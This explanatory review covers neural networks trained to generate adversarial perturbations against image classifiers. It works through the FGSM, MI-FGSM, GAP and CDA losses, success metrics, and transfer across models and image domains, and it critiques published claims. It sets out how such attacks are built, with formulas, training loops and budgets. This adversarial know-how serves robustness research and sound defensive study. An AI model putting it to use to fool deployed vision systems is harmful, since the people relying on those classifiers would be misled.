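# Trained generators of adversarial perturbations and their transfer across models and image domains

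## What is a perturbation generator, and when does its output transfer?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In image classification, the alteration is a faint pattern added to the pixels. A person still recognises the dog or the bus, but the classifier returns some other label. Most attacks compute a new pattern for each image. A perturbation generator is a neural network that produces these patterns. The attacker trains it once, against a classifier they have, and it then turns any image into an adversarial one in a single forward pass (one run of the image through the network), with no further optimisation.

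Generators matter for security mainly because their perturbations can transfer. An image built to mislead one classifier often misleads another, even when the attacker knows nothing about the second one's design or weights. How often this happens depends on how much the two classifiers have in common and on what counts as a success.

### The attacker's position

Let $f(x)$ be the label that a classifier gives to image $x$, and let $y$ be the true label. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) define an untargeted adversarial example as an image $x^{adv}$ close to a correctly classified $x$ for which $f(x^{adv}) \neq y$. A targeted adversarial example must be classified as a specific wrong class, called the target class, which the attacker picks in advance.

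An adversarial image $x^{adv}$ counts as close to the original $x$ if no pixel value changes by more than the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, written $\|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. In most papers, $\epsilon$ is 8, 10 or 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% to 6% of the range. When pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as in some papers, a budget of 16 becomes 16/255. The budget doesn't limit how many values change, and most attacks change nearly all of them.

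An attacker with white-box access knows the architecture and weights of the victim, the classifier under attack, and can compute gradients through it. Any lesser access is black-box. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark of more than a hundred methods, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) divide black-box attacks by what the attacker can observe: the victim's class scores, only its final label, or nothing. In the last kind, called a transfer-based attack, the attacker builds adversarial images on a surrogate model they have full access to, then submits them to a victim they have never queried. Attacks that use trained generators fall into this category. Because the victim returns no feedback, the attacker cannot correct a failed image, and success depends on what the surrogate and the victim share.

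### The iterative baselines

Nearly every paper on generators compares them with three simple attacks that work image by image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the first, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

$J$ is the classifier's loss, usually cross-entropy, which grows as the classifier puts less probability on the true label. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. FGSM moves every value in that direction by the full budget in a single step.

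The reasoning is that networks respond nearly linearly to their inputs. If the loss were exactly linear, with slope $w_i$ at pixel value $i$, then moving each value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of $w_i$ would raise the loss by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, the most possible when no value may change by more than $\epsilon$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so slopes much too small to matter individually add up to a large change in the loss.

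Real losses bend, so the second attack, iterative FGSM (I-FGSM), takes $T$ small steps of size $\alpha$, often $\epsilon/T$, and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\big)\big\}, \qquad x_0 = x$$

The symbol $\Pi_\epsilon$ means "pull any value that has left the budget back to its edge". Momentum I-FGSM (MI-FGSM), which Dong and colleagues proposed, replaces the current gradient with a running sum $g$ of the gradients so far:

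$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}$$

Here $\mu$ sets how much of the accumulated gradient to keep, and the division puts gradients from different steps on the same scale. In a simplified example, both attacks compute the same three scaled gradients for one pixel value: 0.4, then −0.3, then 0.1. I-FGSM moves the value up, down and up again, so it ends one step above where it started. With $\mu = 1$, the running sums are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, all positive, so MI-FGSM moves the value up three steps.

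The three attacks differ in how well they transfer. Dong and colleagues built adversarial images on one network, Inception-v3 (the surrogate), and tested them on another, Inception-v4 (the victim). Inception-v3 is a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. FGSM misled the surrogate on 72.3% of images and the victim on 28.2%. I-FGSM misled the surrogate on every image but the victim on only 22.8%, which they attributed to overfitting. MI-FGSM also misled the surrogate on every image, and it misled the victim on 48.8%. Wang and colleagues later found that the attacks ranked the same way on other networks. From ResNet-50 to VGG-16, at a perturbation budget of 16, FGSM succeeded on 54.6% of images, I-FGSM on 36.5% and MI-FGSM on 57.9%. They used the common settings of ten steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones.

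### A generator and its budget

A generator $G$ is an image-to-image network. Depending on the design, it outputs either the whole altered image or only the pattern to add. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, used the first design. Left to itself, such a network will happily exceed any budget, so they let it output what it likes and then project the result:

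$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\big(\min(x+\epsilon,\ \max(G(x),\ x-\epsilon))\big)$$

For a pixel with value 120, a raw output of 150 and a budget of 10, the inner maximum compares 150 with the lower limit, 110, and keeps 150. The minimum then compares 150 with the upper limit, 130, and keeps 130. The final clip, which holds values between 0 and 255, leaves this unchanged. Any raw output above 130 would give the same result, so once the output passes a limit, only the direction of the change affects the pixel. A raw output of 123 would pass through unchanged. The clip matters only near the ends of the scale. For example, a pixel of 250 can't rise above 255, whatever the budget.

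Other designs enforce the limit differently, which affects what one can compare. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) rescales the network's whole output by one factor, $\min(1, \epsilon/\|G(x)\|_\infty)$. If the largest entry is 30 and the limit $\epsilon$ is 10, every entry shrinks to a third of its size, so a 6 becomes a 2. Projection would have left the 6 unchanged. Both methods keep the perturbation within the limit, but rescaling preserves the relative strengths within the pattern and changes most pixels less than projection does.

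After training, the attacker no longer needs the surrogate, and the generator perturbs each image in one forward pass. A ten-step I-FGSM attack needs ten forward and ten backward passes through the surrogate for each image, and a targeted attack with 300 steps needs thirty times that. Training the generator also uses the surrogate. Naseer and colleagues trained for ten epochs on about 80,000 paintings, which means sending about 800,000 perturbed images forward and back through the surrogate. By this rough count, which leaves out the compute for running the generator itself, training takes as many surrogate passes as attacking about 80,000 images with the ten-step method, or fewer than 3,000 with the 300-step one.

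### Same model, same task, different world

The difficulty of transfer depends on how much the target differs from what the attacker trained with. Naseer and colleagues distinguish three situations, and most later work uses some version of this division.

In the easiest case, called white-box, the surrogate and victim are the same model. The generator must still work on images outside its training set, whereas an iterative attack optimises a perturbation for each image it attacks.

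In cross-model transfer, the victim has a different architecture from the surrogate, or the same architecture with different weights, but does the same task. For example, both might classify photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Cross-domain transfer is the hardest kind, and the term covers two different cases. In the first, the attacker trains the generator on paintings or comics, but the surrogate and the victim are both ImageNet classifiers, so the surrogate has still learned the victim's classes. In the second, the surrogate itself comes from another domain. Naseer and colleagues also trained generators against ChexNet, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, and used them to attack ImageNet classifiers. If the training images are paintings or X-rays too, the attack uses none of the victim's data or labels. Success in the first case is weak evidence of success in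 the second, so a claim of cross-domain transfer is hard to interpret without knowing which case it refers to.

### Counting a success

The literature mostly uses two metrics, which many readers treat as one. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes after perturbation. The untargeted attack success rate is the share of perturbed images that the victim model misclassifies. The two would be identical if the victim classified every clean image correctly, but no ImageNet classifier does.

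Suppose a victim classifies 80 of 100 clean images correctly. An attacker perturbs all 100, with this (invented) result:

| Clean image | Perturbed image | Images | In the fooling rate? | In the attack success rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | 45 | yes | yes |
| right | right | 35 | no | no |
| wrong | same wrong label | 15 | no | yes |
| wrong | another wrong label | 3 | yes | yes |
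| wrong | right | 2 | yes | no |

The fooling rate is 50%. The attack success rate is 63%, and 15 of those 63 points come from images that the victim already misclassified and on which the perturbation had no effect. The same attack scores 56% if we count only the images that the victim first classified correctly (45 of 80), and 43% if we subtract the clean error from the perturbed error, as Naseer and colleagues do in some comparisons.

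The table also shows how much the two main metrics can differ. They disagree only in the third and fifth rows, where the victim misclassified every clean image, so the gap can never exceed the victim's clean error rate. Poursaeed and colleagues rely on this when they call accuracy and fooling ratio highly correlated, assuming a victim that is accurate on natural images.

Fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes, and attack success rate, the share misclassified after the attack, nearly agree for strong attacks but can differ widely for weak ones. Naseer and colleagues attacked the ImageNet classifier VGG-19 with a generator trained against that same network, at a perturbation budget of 10. The fooling rate was 99.61%, and accuracy fell to 0.38%, which gives an attack success rate of 99.62%. When they added Gaussian noise at the same budget instead, the fooling rate was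 23.59%, but accuracy was 64.65%, which gives an attack success rate of more than 35%. The noise requires no surrogate model, so an attack with a success rate of 40% is only slightly better than a method that learns nothing. Papers should therefore report a noise baseline alongside low transfer figures, and results that use different metrics should not be ranked together.

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the fooling rate in two ways. In its list of terms, the rate is the share of images misclassified. A page later, it is the fraction that also fool the victim among adversarial examples that fool the surrogate. Under the second definition, an attack that fools the surrogate on 40 images in 100, and the victim on 30 of those 40, has a fooling rate of 75%.

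The attack success rate is less ambiguous for targeted attacks. It is the share of perturbed images that the victim assigns to the target class, and a change to any other label counts as a failure. The only complication is that the classifier may already place an unperturbed image in the target class. Such an image needs no attack, so careful researchers leave it out.

### Where the idea came from

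Generators build on two earlier ideas. The first is the universal perturbation, one fixed pattern that misleads a model on most images to which it is added. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such patterns without a generator. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the algorithm computes the smallest extra push that would, adds it to the pattern, and projects the sum back into the budget. It repeats this over several passes until the pattern fools enough of the set. With 10,000 training images and a budget of 10, the patterns changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of validation images, depending on the network. The patterns also fooled networks they were not computed on. A pattern computed on VGG-19 had fooling rates from 53.6% to 73.5% on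 five other architectures, while one computed on GoogLeNet had rates from 39.2% to 46.2%. Evidently, a perturbation that does not depend on the image can exploit something that separately trained classifiers have in common.

*Adversarial Transformation Networks* (Baluja and Fischer, 2017), a precursor of later generators, trained networks to alter handwritten digits so that a classifier would read them as a chosen digit. The altered images transferred badly. One set of networks, with one network per target digit, succeeded on 82.5% of images against the classifier it was trained on, but the same altered images succeeded only 7.7% to 28.9% of the time against four other classifiers. One of the four had the same architecture as the original and differed only in its random starting weights, yet success against it was just 15.7%. Training against three classifiers at once raised success on the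 two still unseen from 15.7% to 34.7% and from 28.9% to 64.1%.

These percentages are not directly comparable with those for universal perturbations, because Baluja and Fischer ran targeted attacks, which are harder, and set no fixed budget. Their training objective only penalised distance from the original image, with an adjustable weight. In one of their designs, success against the training classifier rose from 69.1% to 95.9% as they relaxed this penalty. Later the same year, Poursaeed and colleagues combined the two approaches in a network trained under a hard budget, which could produce either one universal pattern or a separate perturbation for each image.

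## How is a generator trained against a surrogate model?

Training a perturbation generator means adjusting its weights until its output images mislead one fixed classifier, the surrogate. The set-up borrows from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator makes images, a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones, and the two train against each other. In a perturbation attack the surrogate replaces the discriminator, and some papers still call it the discriminator. But the surrogate is already trained and doesn't adapt to the generator. *NAG* (2017), a method for producing many different universal perturbations for one classifier, made this substitution explicitly. Poursaeed and colleagues did the same at about the same time in their method, generative adversarial perturbations (GAP). They also found that adding a GAN's usual loss, which rewards realistic images, to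 the loss that rewards fooling the classifier made the results worse.

### One training step

*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, the 2019 paper by Naseer and colleagues whose method later papers call CDA, sets out the procedure as a short loop:

1. Take a small batch of training images $x$.
2. Run them through the generator $G_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. The raw output can depart from $x$ by any amount.
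3. Project the raw output into the perturbation budget, which gives the adversarial images $x'$.
4. Run $x'$ through the frozen surrogate to get its logits $a'$, the raw class scores.
5. Compute a loss from the logits.
6. Send the gradient of the loss back through the surrogate and the projection into the generator, and update $\theta$.

By the chain rule, the gradient in the last step is a product of four factors:

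$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a'}\cdot\frac{\partial a'}{\partial x'}\cdot\frac{\partial x'}{\partial G_\theta(x)}\cdot\frac{\partial G_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta}$$

The first two factors together are the pixel gradient that FGSM and its iterative variants use. An iterative attack uses that gradient to perturb only one image, whereas generator training uses it to update weights that affect every image the generator processes later.

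Freezing the surrogate takes almost no code. *train.py*, the training script for a 2021 successor to CDA, switches the surrogate to evaluation mode and passes only the generator's weights to the optimiser. Gradients still flow back through the surrogate to the generator, but the surrogate's weights don't change.

The third factor, the projection, has a derivative of zero wherever the raw output lies beyond the limit, because a small change there leaves the projected pixel the same. Those pixels contribute no gradient, so the generator learns only from pixels whose raw output lies inside the budget. Its convolutional weights are shared across the image, however, so these updates also change its output at the other pixels. With GAP's rescaling, by contrast, every raw value still affects the final perturbation.

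Because the projection is outside the network, the attacker can also change the budget after training. The official code, *Pytorch Implementation of "Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations"*, sets the budget separately when the generator runs. A budget of 255 removes the limit and shows the raw output, which looks like a heavily stylised picture if the generator was trained on paintings.

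### The network and its training images

Poursaeed and colleagues compared two image-to-image networks as generators. One was a U-Net, an encoder-decoder with shortcuts that carry fine detail from early layers directly to late ones. The other was a residual encoder-decoder from work on fast style transfer, which repaints photographs in the style of an artwork. The residual network did better in most of their experiments, and Naseer and colleagues adopted it too.

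The file *generators.py*, which credits the CDA code, spells out the layers. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels:

| Stage | Layers | Output size |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer | one 7×7 convolution | 64 channels, 224×224 |
| Encoder | two 3×3 convolutions, each halving the resolution | 256 channels, 56×56 |
| Middle | six residual blocks | 256 channels, 56×56 |
| Decoder | two transposed convolutions, each doubling the resolution | 64 channels, 224×224 |
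| Output layer | one 7×7 convolution, then tanh | 3 channels, 224×224 |

A residual block computes a correction with two convolutions and adds it to its input, so a block that has learned nothing useful can leave its input nearly unchanged. The final tanh outputs values between −1 and 1, which the code shifts and halves to fit the pixel range of 0 to 1. By a layer-by-layer count, the network has about 7.8 million weights, nine tenths of them in the six residual blocks. No layer requires a fixed image size, so the trained network can perturb images of other sizes.

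Naseer and colleagues trained generators on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics, 10,000 chest X-rays, or the 1.2 million images of the ImageNet training set. They ran ten epochs on each of the first three collections. Counting repeats, a generator trained on X-rays saw about 100,000 images and one trained on paintings saw about 800,000, so comparing these training sets doesn't separate the effect of the kind of image from the effect of the amount of training. They trained each generator against one surrogate. The surrogates were four ImageNet classifiers (VGG-16, VGG-19, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152) and ChexNet, the chest X-ray network. They used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0001.

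The generator can be trained on images that have no correct ImageNet label, such as paintings. An ImageNet classifier returns 1,000 scores for any picture, so Naseer and colleagues use the surrogate's top-scoring class on the clean image as the label $y$. The generator then learns perturbations that move the surrogate's prediction away from that class.

### GAP's losses

For untargeted attacks, GAP starts from the cross-entropy $H = -\log p'_y$, where $p'_y$ is the probability that the surrogate gives the true class on the perturbed image. A good attack makes $H$ large. Poursaeed and colleagues trained the generator to minimise

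$$L_{\mathrm{GAP}} = -\log H$$

which falls as $H$ rises. The extra logarithm was an empirical choice: they reported that it gave good results. They also tried minimising $\log H$ for the class that the surrogate considered least likely, and this did about as well. Their targeted version minimises $\log H$ for the target class.

At a perturbation budget of 10, the image-dependent generator fooled the network it was trained against on 80.8% of images for VGG-16, 84.1% for VGG-19 and 98.3% for Inception-v3. For Inception-v3, it took 0.28 milliseconds per image to generate a perturbation on a Titan Xp graphics card. Targeted attacks on Inception-v3 had an average success rate of 89.1% over ten randomly chosen target classes.

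The same network can also make a universal perturbation. The attacker feeds it one fixed pattern of random noise instead of an image and adds the output to every image. These perturbations had fooling rates of 83.7% on VGG-16, 80.1% on VGG-19 and 82.7% on Inception-v3. On VGG-16, the universal perturbation had a higher fooling rate than perturbations generated separately for each image. A generator that adapts to each image could in principle learn to output this universal perturbation for every image, so its lower rate is probably due to imperfect training rather than a limit of the network.

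Poursaeed and colleagues measured cross-model transfer only for universal patterns, and under a different kind of budget, which capped the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation at 2,000. Spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this is about 5 per pixel value, but the changes can be larger at some pixel values than at others. A pattern trained against VGG-16 had a fooling rate of 89.6% on the closely related VGG-19 and 52.2% on ResNet-152. A pattern trained against ResNet-152 had a rate of 31.9% on VGG-16. They then trained one generator against VGG-16 and VGG-19 together, using a weighted sum of the two losses. Its rate on ResNet-152 was 54.1%, only about two points higher than with VGG-16 alone, perhaps because the two surrogates are so alike.

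### The relativistic loss

Naseer and colleagues start from plain cross-entropy, without GAP's outer logarithm, and have the generator maximise it. Their objection is that this loss looks only at the perturbed image and ignores how the surrogate scored the clean one. They replace it with a relativistic cross-entropy, an idea that they took from work on GANs. If $a$ is the vector of logits for the clean image and $a'$ the vector for the perturbed image, the two losses are

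$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log\frac{e^{a'_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k}}, \qquad \mathrm{RCE} = -\log\frac{e^{a'_y-a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k-a_k}}$$

The second loss is ordinary cross-entropy applied to the change in each logit. It is large when the logit of class $y$ has dropped by more than the others, whatever their initial values. Equivalently, the loss divides each class's new probability by its old one and takes the negative log of class $y$'s share of the total.

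The objective can't literally force the surrogate to keep high confidence on clean images, as the paper says it does, because the surrogate is frozen. The generator doesn't change the clean image either, so $a$ is a constant for each training image and only affects how strongly that image influences training. The paper's targeted loss also adds a cross-entropy term for the clean image to the usual term for the target class, but the clean term doesn't depend on $\theta$ and so contributes no gradient.

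The paper's definitions are also inconsistent. The method section defines the surrogate's output as class probabilities, while the gradient analysis uses logits. The choice matters because a difference between two probabilities always lies between −1 and 1. With 1,000 classes, a relativistic loss built on such differences would start at about 6.9 and could never exceed 7.9, so training could barely increase it. A loss built on logits has no such ceiling. The training almost certainly used logits, since the loss in *train.py* takes the surrogate's raw outputs and converts them to probabilities itself. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, also faulted the notation for writing the surrogate as a function of two images when it takes one.

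### The gradients, worked through

The same reviewer complained that the submission never explained why the loss should help. The published version answers with an analysis of gradients. Let $p'_i$ be the surrogate's probability for class $i$ on the perturbed image, and let $r_i$ be the corresponding quantity for the differences $a'-a$. Then

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial a'_i} = p'_i - [i=y], \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{RCE}}{\partial a'_i} = r_i - [i=y]$$

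where $[i=y]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. For the true class both gradients are negative, so raising the loss means lowering that logit.

Suppose there are three classes, the clean logits are (6, 1, 0), and the first class is correct. Before the generator has changed anything, the perturbed logits are the same. The surrogate gives the true class a probability of 0.991, so the cross-entropy gradient with respect to that class's logit is 0.991 − 1, or about −0.009. The attack makes little progress at first because the surrogate is so confident that small changes in the logits hardly affect the loss. The relativistic loss uses the differences between the perturbed and clean logits, which are all zero here, so each $r_i$ is one third and the gradient is −0.667, about 73 times larger. With 1,000 classes it would be −0.999, however confident the surrogate was.

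Now suppose training has moved the perturbed logits to (2, 3, 0), so the surrogate prefers the second class. The true class has a probability of 0.26 and a cross-entropy gradient of about −0.74. The differences are (−4, 2, 0), which give $r_y = 0.002$ and a relativistic gradient of about −0.998. The relativistic gradient is still larger in magnitude, but now by only about a third.

The logarithm in GAP's loss also fixes the weak gradient at the start of training. Differentiating $-\log H$ divides the cross-entropy gradient by $H$. When the surrogate is confident, $H$ is about as small as that gradient, so the two cancel. The table gives the size of the gradient on the true-class logit under each loss.

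| Perturbed logits | Plain cross-entropy | GAP's $-\log H$ | Relativistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 1, 0), not yet perturbed | 0.009 | 0.995 | 0.667 |
| (2, 3, 0), surrogate fooled | 0.741 | 0.549 | 0.998 |

The ratio of these numbers probably matters more than their size. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been, so multiplying the whole loss by 70 would barely change the updates. Adam doesn't even out the differences between images in a batch, however. Under plain cross-entropy, the gradient on the logit is about 80 times larger for the image that already fools the surrogate than for the one that doesn't, so most of the training signal comes from images that already fool the surrogate. Under the relativistic loss it is only 1.5 times larger, and under GAP's loss it is nearly twice as large for the image that doesn't yet fool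 the surrogate. This is a plausible reason for the relativistic loss to train a better generator than plain cross-entropy does, but not for it to beat GAP's loss.

### What the sketch proof establishes

Naseer and colleagues offer a "sketch proof" that the relativistic gradient is always the larger one. For the true-class logit the conclusion is right, provided the surrogate ranks class $y$ first on the clean image. The relativistic gradient is larger exactly when $r_y < p'_y$, and rearranging that inequality gives

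$$\sum_{k\neq y} e^{a'_k}\left(e^{a_y-a_k}-1\right) > 0$$

If $a_y$ exceeds every other clean logit, every term in the sum is positive and the inequality holds for any perturbed image at all.

The paper's own argument is less secure because it relies on the claim that $\sum_{k\neq y} e^{a'_k-a_k}$ exceeds $\sum_{k\neq y} e^{a'_k}$. The claim fails in the example above, where at perturbed logits (2, 3, 0) the first sum is 8.4 and the second is 21.1. Adding a constant to all the clean logits can change which sum is larger without changing any prediction, so the claim can't justify the conclusion.

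The further claim that the relativistic gradient remains larger in magnitude even if the surrogate misclassifies the clean image is false in general. Suppose the clean logits are (1, 6, 0) and the first class is correct. Before any perturbation, the cross-entropy gradient for that class is −0.993 and the relativistic gradient is −0.667. This case never arises if the label $y$ is the surrogate's own prediction on the clean image, as it must be for paintings.

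Even a tidy proof would cover only the gradient at the surrogate's logits, the first of the four factors in the chain rule, and not a victim model with different weights. To explain transfer to such a victim, the paper suggests that the generator learns from the loss a "contrastive" signal that does not depend on the kind of image it was trained on, but this is a conjecture.

The paper supports its claim of larger gradients with a plot of the two losses and their gradients over the steps of an MI-FGSM attack on VGG-16, for 100 random images. Both the loss and the gradient are higher for the relativistic loss. But MI-FGSM is an iterative attack that doesn't use a generator. As Dong and colleagues designed it, it also rescales each gradient and then keeps only the sign of the running sum, so a larger gradient doesn't produce a larger step. The loss curves aren't comparable either, because with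 1,000 classes the relativistic loss is 6.9 before the attack begins, while plain cross-entropy is near zero for a confidently classified image.

### The ablation

Better evidence comes from an ablation, a test that changes one component and holds the rest fixed. Naseer and colleagues trained a generator against ResNet-152 on paintings, once with plain cross-entropy and once with the relativistic loss, and measured fooling rates against four victim models on the ImageNet validation set.

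| Victim | Plain cross-entropy | Relativistic | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 79.21% | 86.95% | 7.74 |
| VGG-19 | 78.96% | 85.88% | 6.92 |
| SqueezeNet | 69.32% | 77.81% | 8.49 |
| DenseNet-121 | 66.45% | 75.21% | 8.76 |

The gain is similar on all four victims, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one architecture. However, it was measured with only one surrogate and one training set, and the paper doesn't report how much it varies over repeated runs. In a supplementary figure, the relativistic loss also does better on tests of how far each loss moves the logits and how well the attacks transfer to classes the surrogate never learned.

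The generator achieves most of its transfer without the relativistic loss. A universal perturbation computed on ResNet-152 with the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, at a budget of 10, has a fooling rate of 47.0% on VGG-16. A generator trained with plain cross-entropy adds about 32 points, and the relativistic loss adds about 8 more. The comparison is fair with respect to budget, since the relativistic figures in the ablation match those that the paper reports elsewhere for a budget of 10.

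The ablation leaves out GAP's logarithmic loss, but the paper compares the full CDA method with GAP on the networks each generator was trained against. At a budget of 10, CDA trained on ImageNet images had a fooling rate of 99.75% on VGG-16, against 80.8% for GAP. On Inception-v3 the difference was under one point. The GAP figures are those published by Poursaeed and colleagues. The two methods differ in both the loss and how they enforce the budget. CDA's projection can hold most pixels at the limit, while GAP's rescaling usually leaves them below it, so some of the 19-point difference on VGG-16 may come from the projection rather than the relativistic loss.

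Later work kept the training loop but changed the inputs to the loss. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) uses the same generator architecture and a frozen surrogate, but trains the generator to make perturbed images match a collection of target-class images. Wang and colleagues describe it as an extension of CDA that also perturbs augmented copies of the training images. Other later methods compute the loss from the surrogate's intermediate features instead of its class scores.

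## Can a generator fool classifiers trained on images and classes it never saw?

*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* showed that a generator trained on paintings can change nearly every label that some ImageNet classifiers give to photographs. In that experiment, only the training images came from another domain, and the surrogate was itself an ImageNet classifier. When Naseer and colleagues also took the surrogate from another domain, their generators did much worse, in some cases barely better than random noise. Later methods, which attack general visual features instead of class scores, do far better against classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft. However, they may also benefit from those classifiers having first been trained on ImageNet.

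### Foreign training images

Naseer and colleagues measured these fooling rates on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images at a perturbation budget of 10. An asterisk marks a victim that is also the surrogate.

| Surrogate | Training images | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | paintings | 99.58%* | 98.97% | 47.90% |
| VGG-16 | comics | 99.83%* | 99.56% | 58.18% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 99.75%* | 99.44% | 52.64% |
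| ResNet-152 | paintings | 86.95% | 85.88% | 98.03%* |
| ResNet-152 | comics | 88.94% | 88.84% | 94.18%* |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 95.40% | 93.26% | 99.02%* |

The kind of training image matters less than the choice of surrogate. In this table, changing the training images shifts the fooling rate on an unseen victim by at most about ten points. Swapping surrogate and victim has a much larger effect. Of the generators trained on paintings, the one trained against ResNet-152 fools VGG-16 on 86.95% of images, while the one trained against VGG-16 fools ResNet-152 on only 47.90%.

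The paper doesn't explain this asymmetry. VGG networks may be slightly easier to disturb, since Gaussian noise fools VGG-19 about 5.5 points more often than ResNet-50. That difference is far too small to account for a gap of 39 points. The asymmetry also depends on the attack. The universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues transfer better from VGG-16 to ResNet-152 (63.4%) than in reverse (47.0%). One fixed pattern computed on VGG-16 therefore fooled ResNet-152 more often than any of the three generators trained against VGG-16 did.

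The paper's abstract reports success rates of up to about 99% at this budget for generators trained on paintings, cartoons or medical images. The rates near 99% in the table all come from attacks on the surrogate itself, or from attacks on one VGG network using a very similar VGG network as the surrogate. None involves medical images, which appear only in a separate experiment with much lower rates.

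### A foreign surrogate

In that experiment the surrogate was ChexNet, the chest X-ray network. Naseer and colleagues trained generators against it on X-rays, paintings and comics, then attacked ImageNet classifiers. These are the fooling rates at a budget of 10, next to those for Gaussian noise:

| Perturbation | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 23.59% | 18.06% | 17.05% |
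| Generator trained on X-rays | 40.81% | 22.00% | 20.53% |
| Generator trained on paintings | 47.12% | 31.52% | 29.00% |
| Generator trained on comics | 48.47% | 33.69% | 31.81% |

On ResNet-50, the X-ray generator beats noise by only four points. The comics generator beats it by nearly 16, but ResNet-50 still classifies 59.26% of the perturbed images correctly. The last victim has the same architecture as the surrogate, ChexNet, which is a DenseNet-121, yet it has the lowest fooling rates of the three. A shared architecture evidently does little to help perturbations transfer between networks trained on very different data.

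X-rays may make poor training images because they contain little texture, which ImageNet classifiers rely on heavily. The X-ray training set was also the smallest, which could equally be the cause.

The paper's conclusion reports success rates of about 88% for generators trained on X-rays and about 72% for those trained on comics, without any knowledge of the attacked classifier's data or labels. Both figures are for a perturbation budget of 32, twice the largest in common use. At that budget, Gaussian noise alone changes 61.07% of VGG-19's predicted labels and 47.21% of ResNet-50's.

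In a smaller test in the supplement, Naseer and colleagues changed the classes but kept the same kind of image. They split ImageNet into two halves of 500 classes each and trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 from scratch on each half, so the two sets of networks shared no classes or starting weights. But they used the test only to compare the relativistic loss with plain cross-entropy, and all the images were ImageNet photographs.

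### Features instead of class scores

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, called the transfer from ChexNet "moderate" and started from ImageNet instead. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim has no reason to start from X-rays, while ImageNet is large, covers most everyday categories, and has many free pre-trained classifiers. Their method, BIA, trains the generator on ImageNet against an ImageNet classifier, then attacks classifiers for other tasks without querying them or using any of the victim's data.

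The classes "police van" and "ostrich" mean nothing to a classifier of bird species, so a loss built on ImageNet's class scores risks teaching the generator things that only matter on ImageNet. BIA instead uses the intermediate features $f^L$, the activations at a middle layer $L$ of the surrogate, and trains the generator to minimise

$$\cos\big(f^L(x'),\, f^L(x)\big) = \frac{f^L(x')\cdot f^L(x)}{\|f^L(x')\|\;\|f^L(x)\|}$$

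The cosine is 1 when the features of the clean and perturbed images point in the same direction, and it falls as their directions diverge. If a clean image has features (3, 1), a perturbation that doubles them to (6, 2) leaves the cosine at 1, while one that changes them to (1, 3) lowers it to 0.6. The generator therefore has to change the features' relative sizes rather than scale them all equally. The loss needs no labels because it compares only features.

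Zhang and colleagues also found that deep layers of the surrogate worked best against ImageNet classifiers, while shallow and middle layers did better in other domains. This fits the idea that early layers detect general patterns and late ones specialise in the surrogate's classes. In ResNet-152, an early layer was best against classifiers of small images, and a middle layer was best against classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft.

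### Random normalisation and attention

BIA has two optional additions. The first deals with differences in brightness and contrast between image collections. A classifier normally subtracts a fixed mean $\mu$ from each pixel value and divides by a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$. Image collections differ widely in these statistics: the standard deviation of ImageNet is about twice that of SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. During training, random normalisation passes both the clean and the perturbed image through

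$$\mathrm{RN}(x) = \sigma\cdot\frac{x-\mu'}{\sigma'} + \mu$$

with $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ drawn at random. The surrogate then applies its usual normalisation, which cancels $\mu$ and $\sigma$ and leaves $(x-\mu')/\sigma'$. In effect, each image reaches the surrogate with random statistics in place of ImageNet's.

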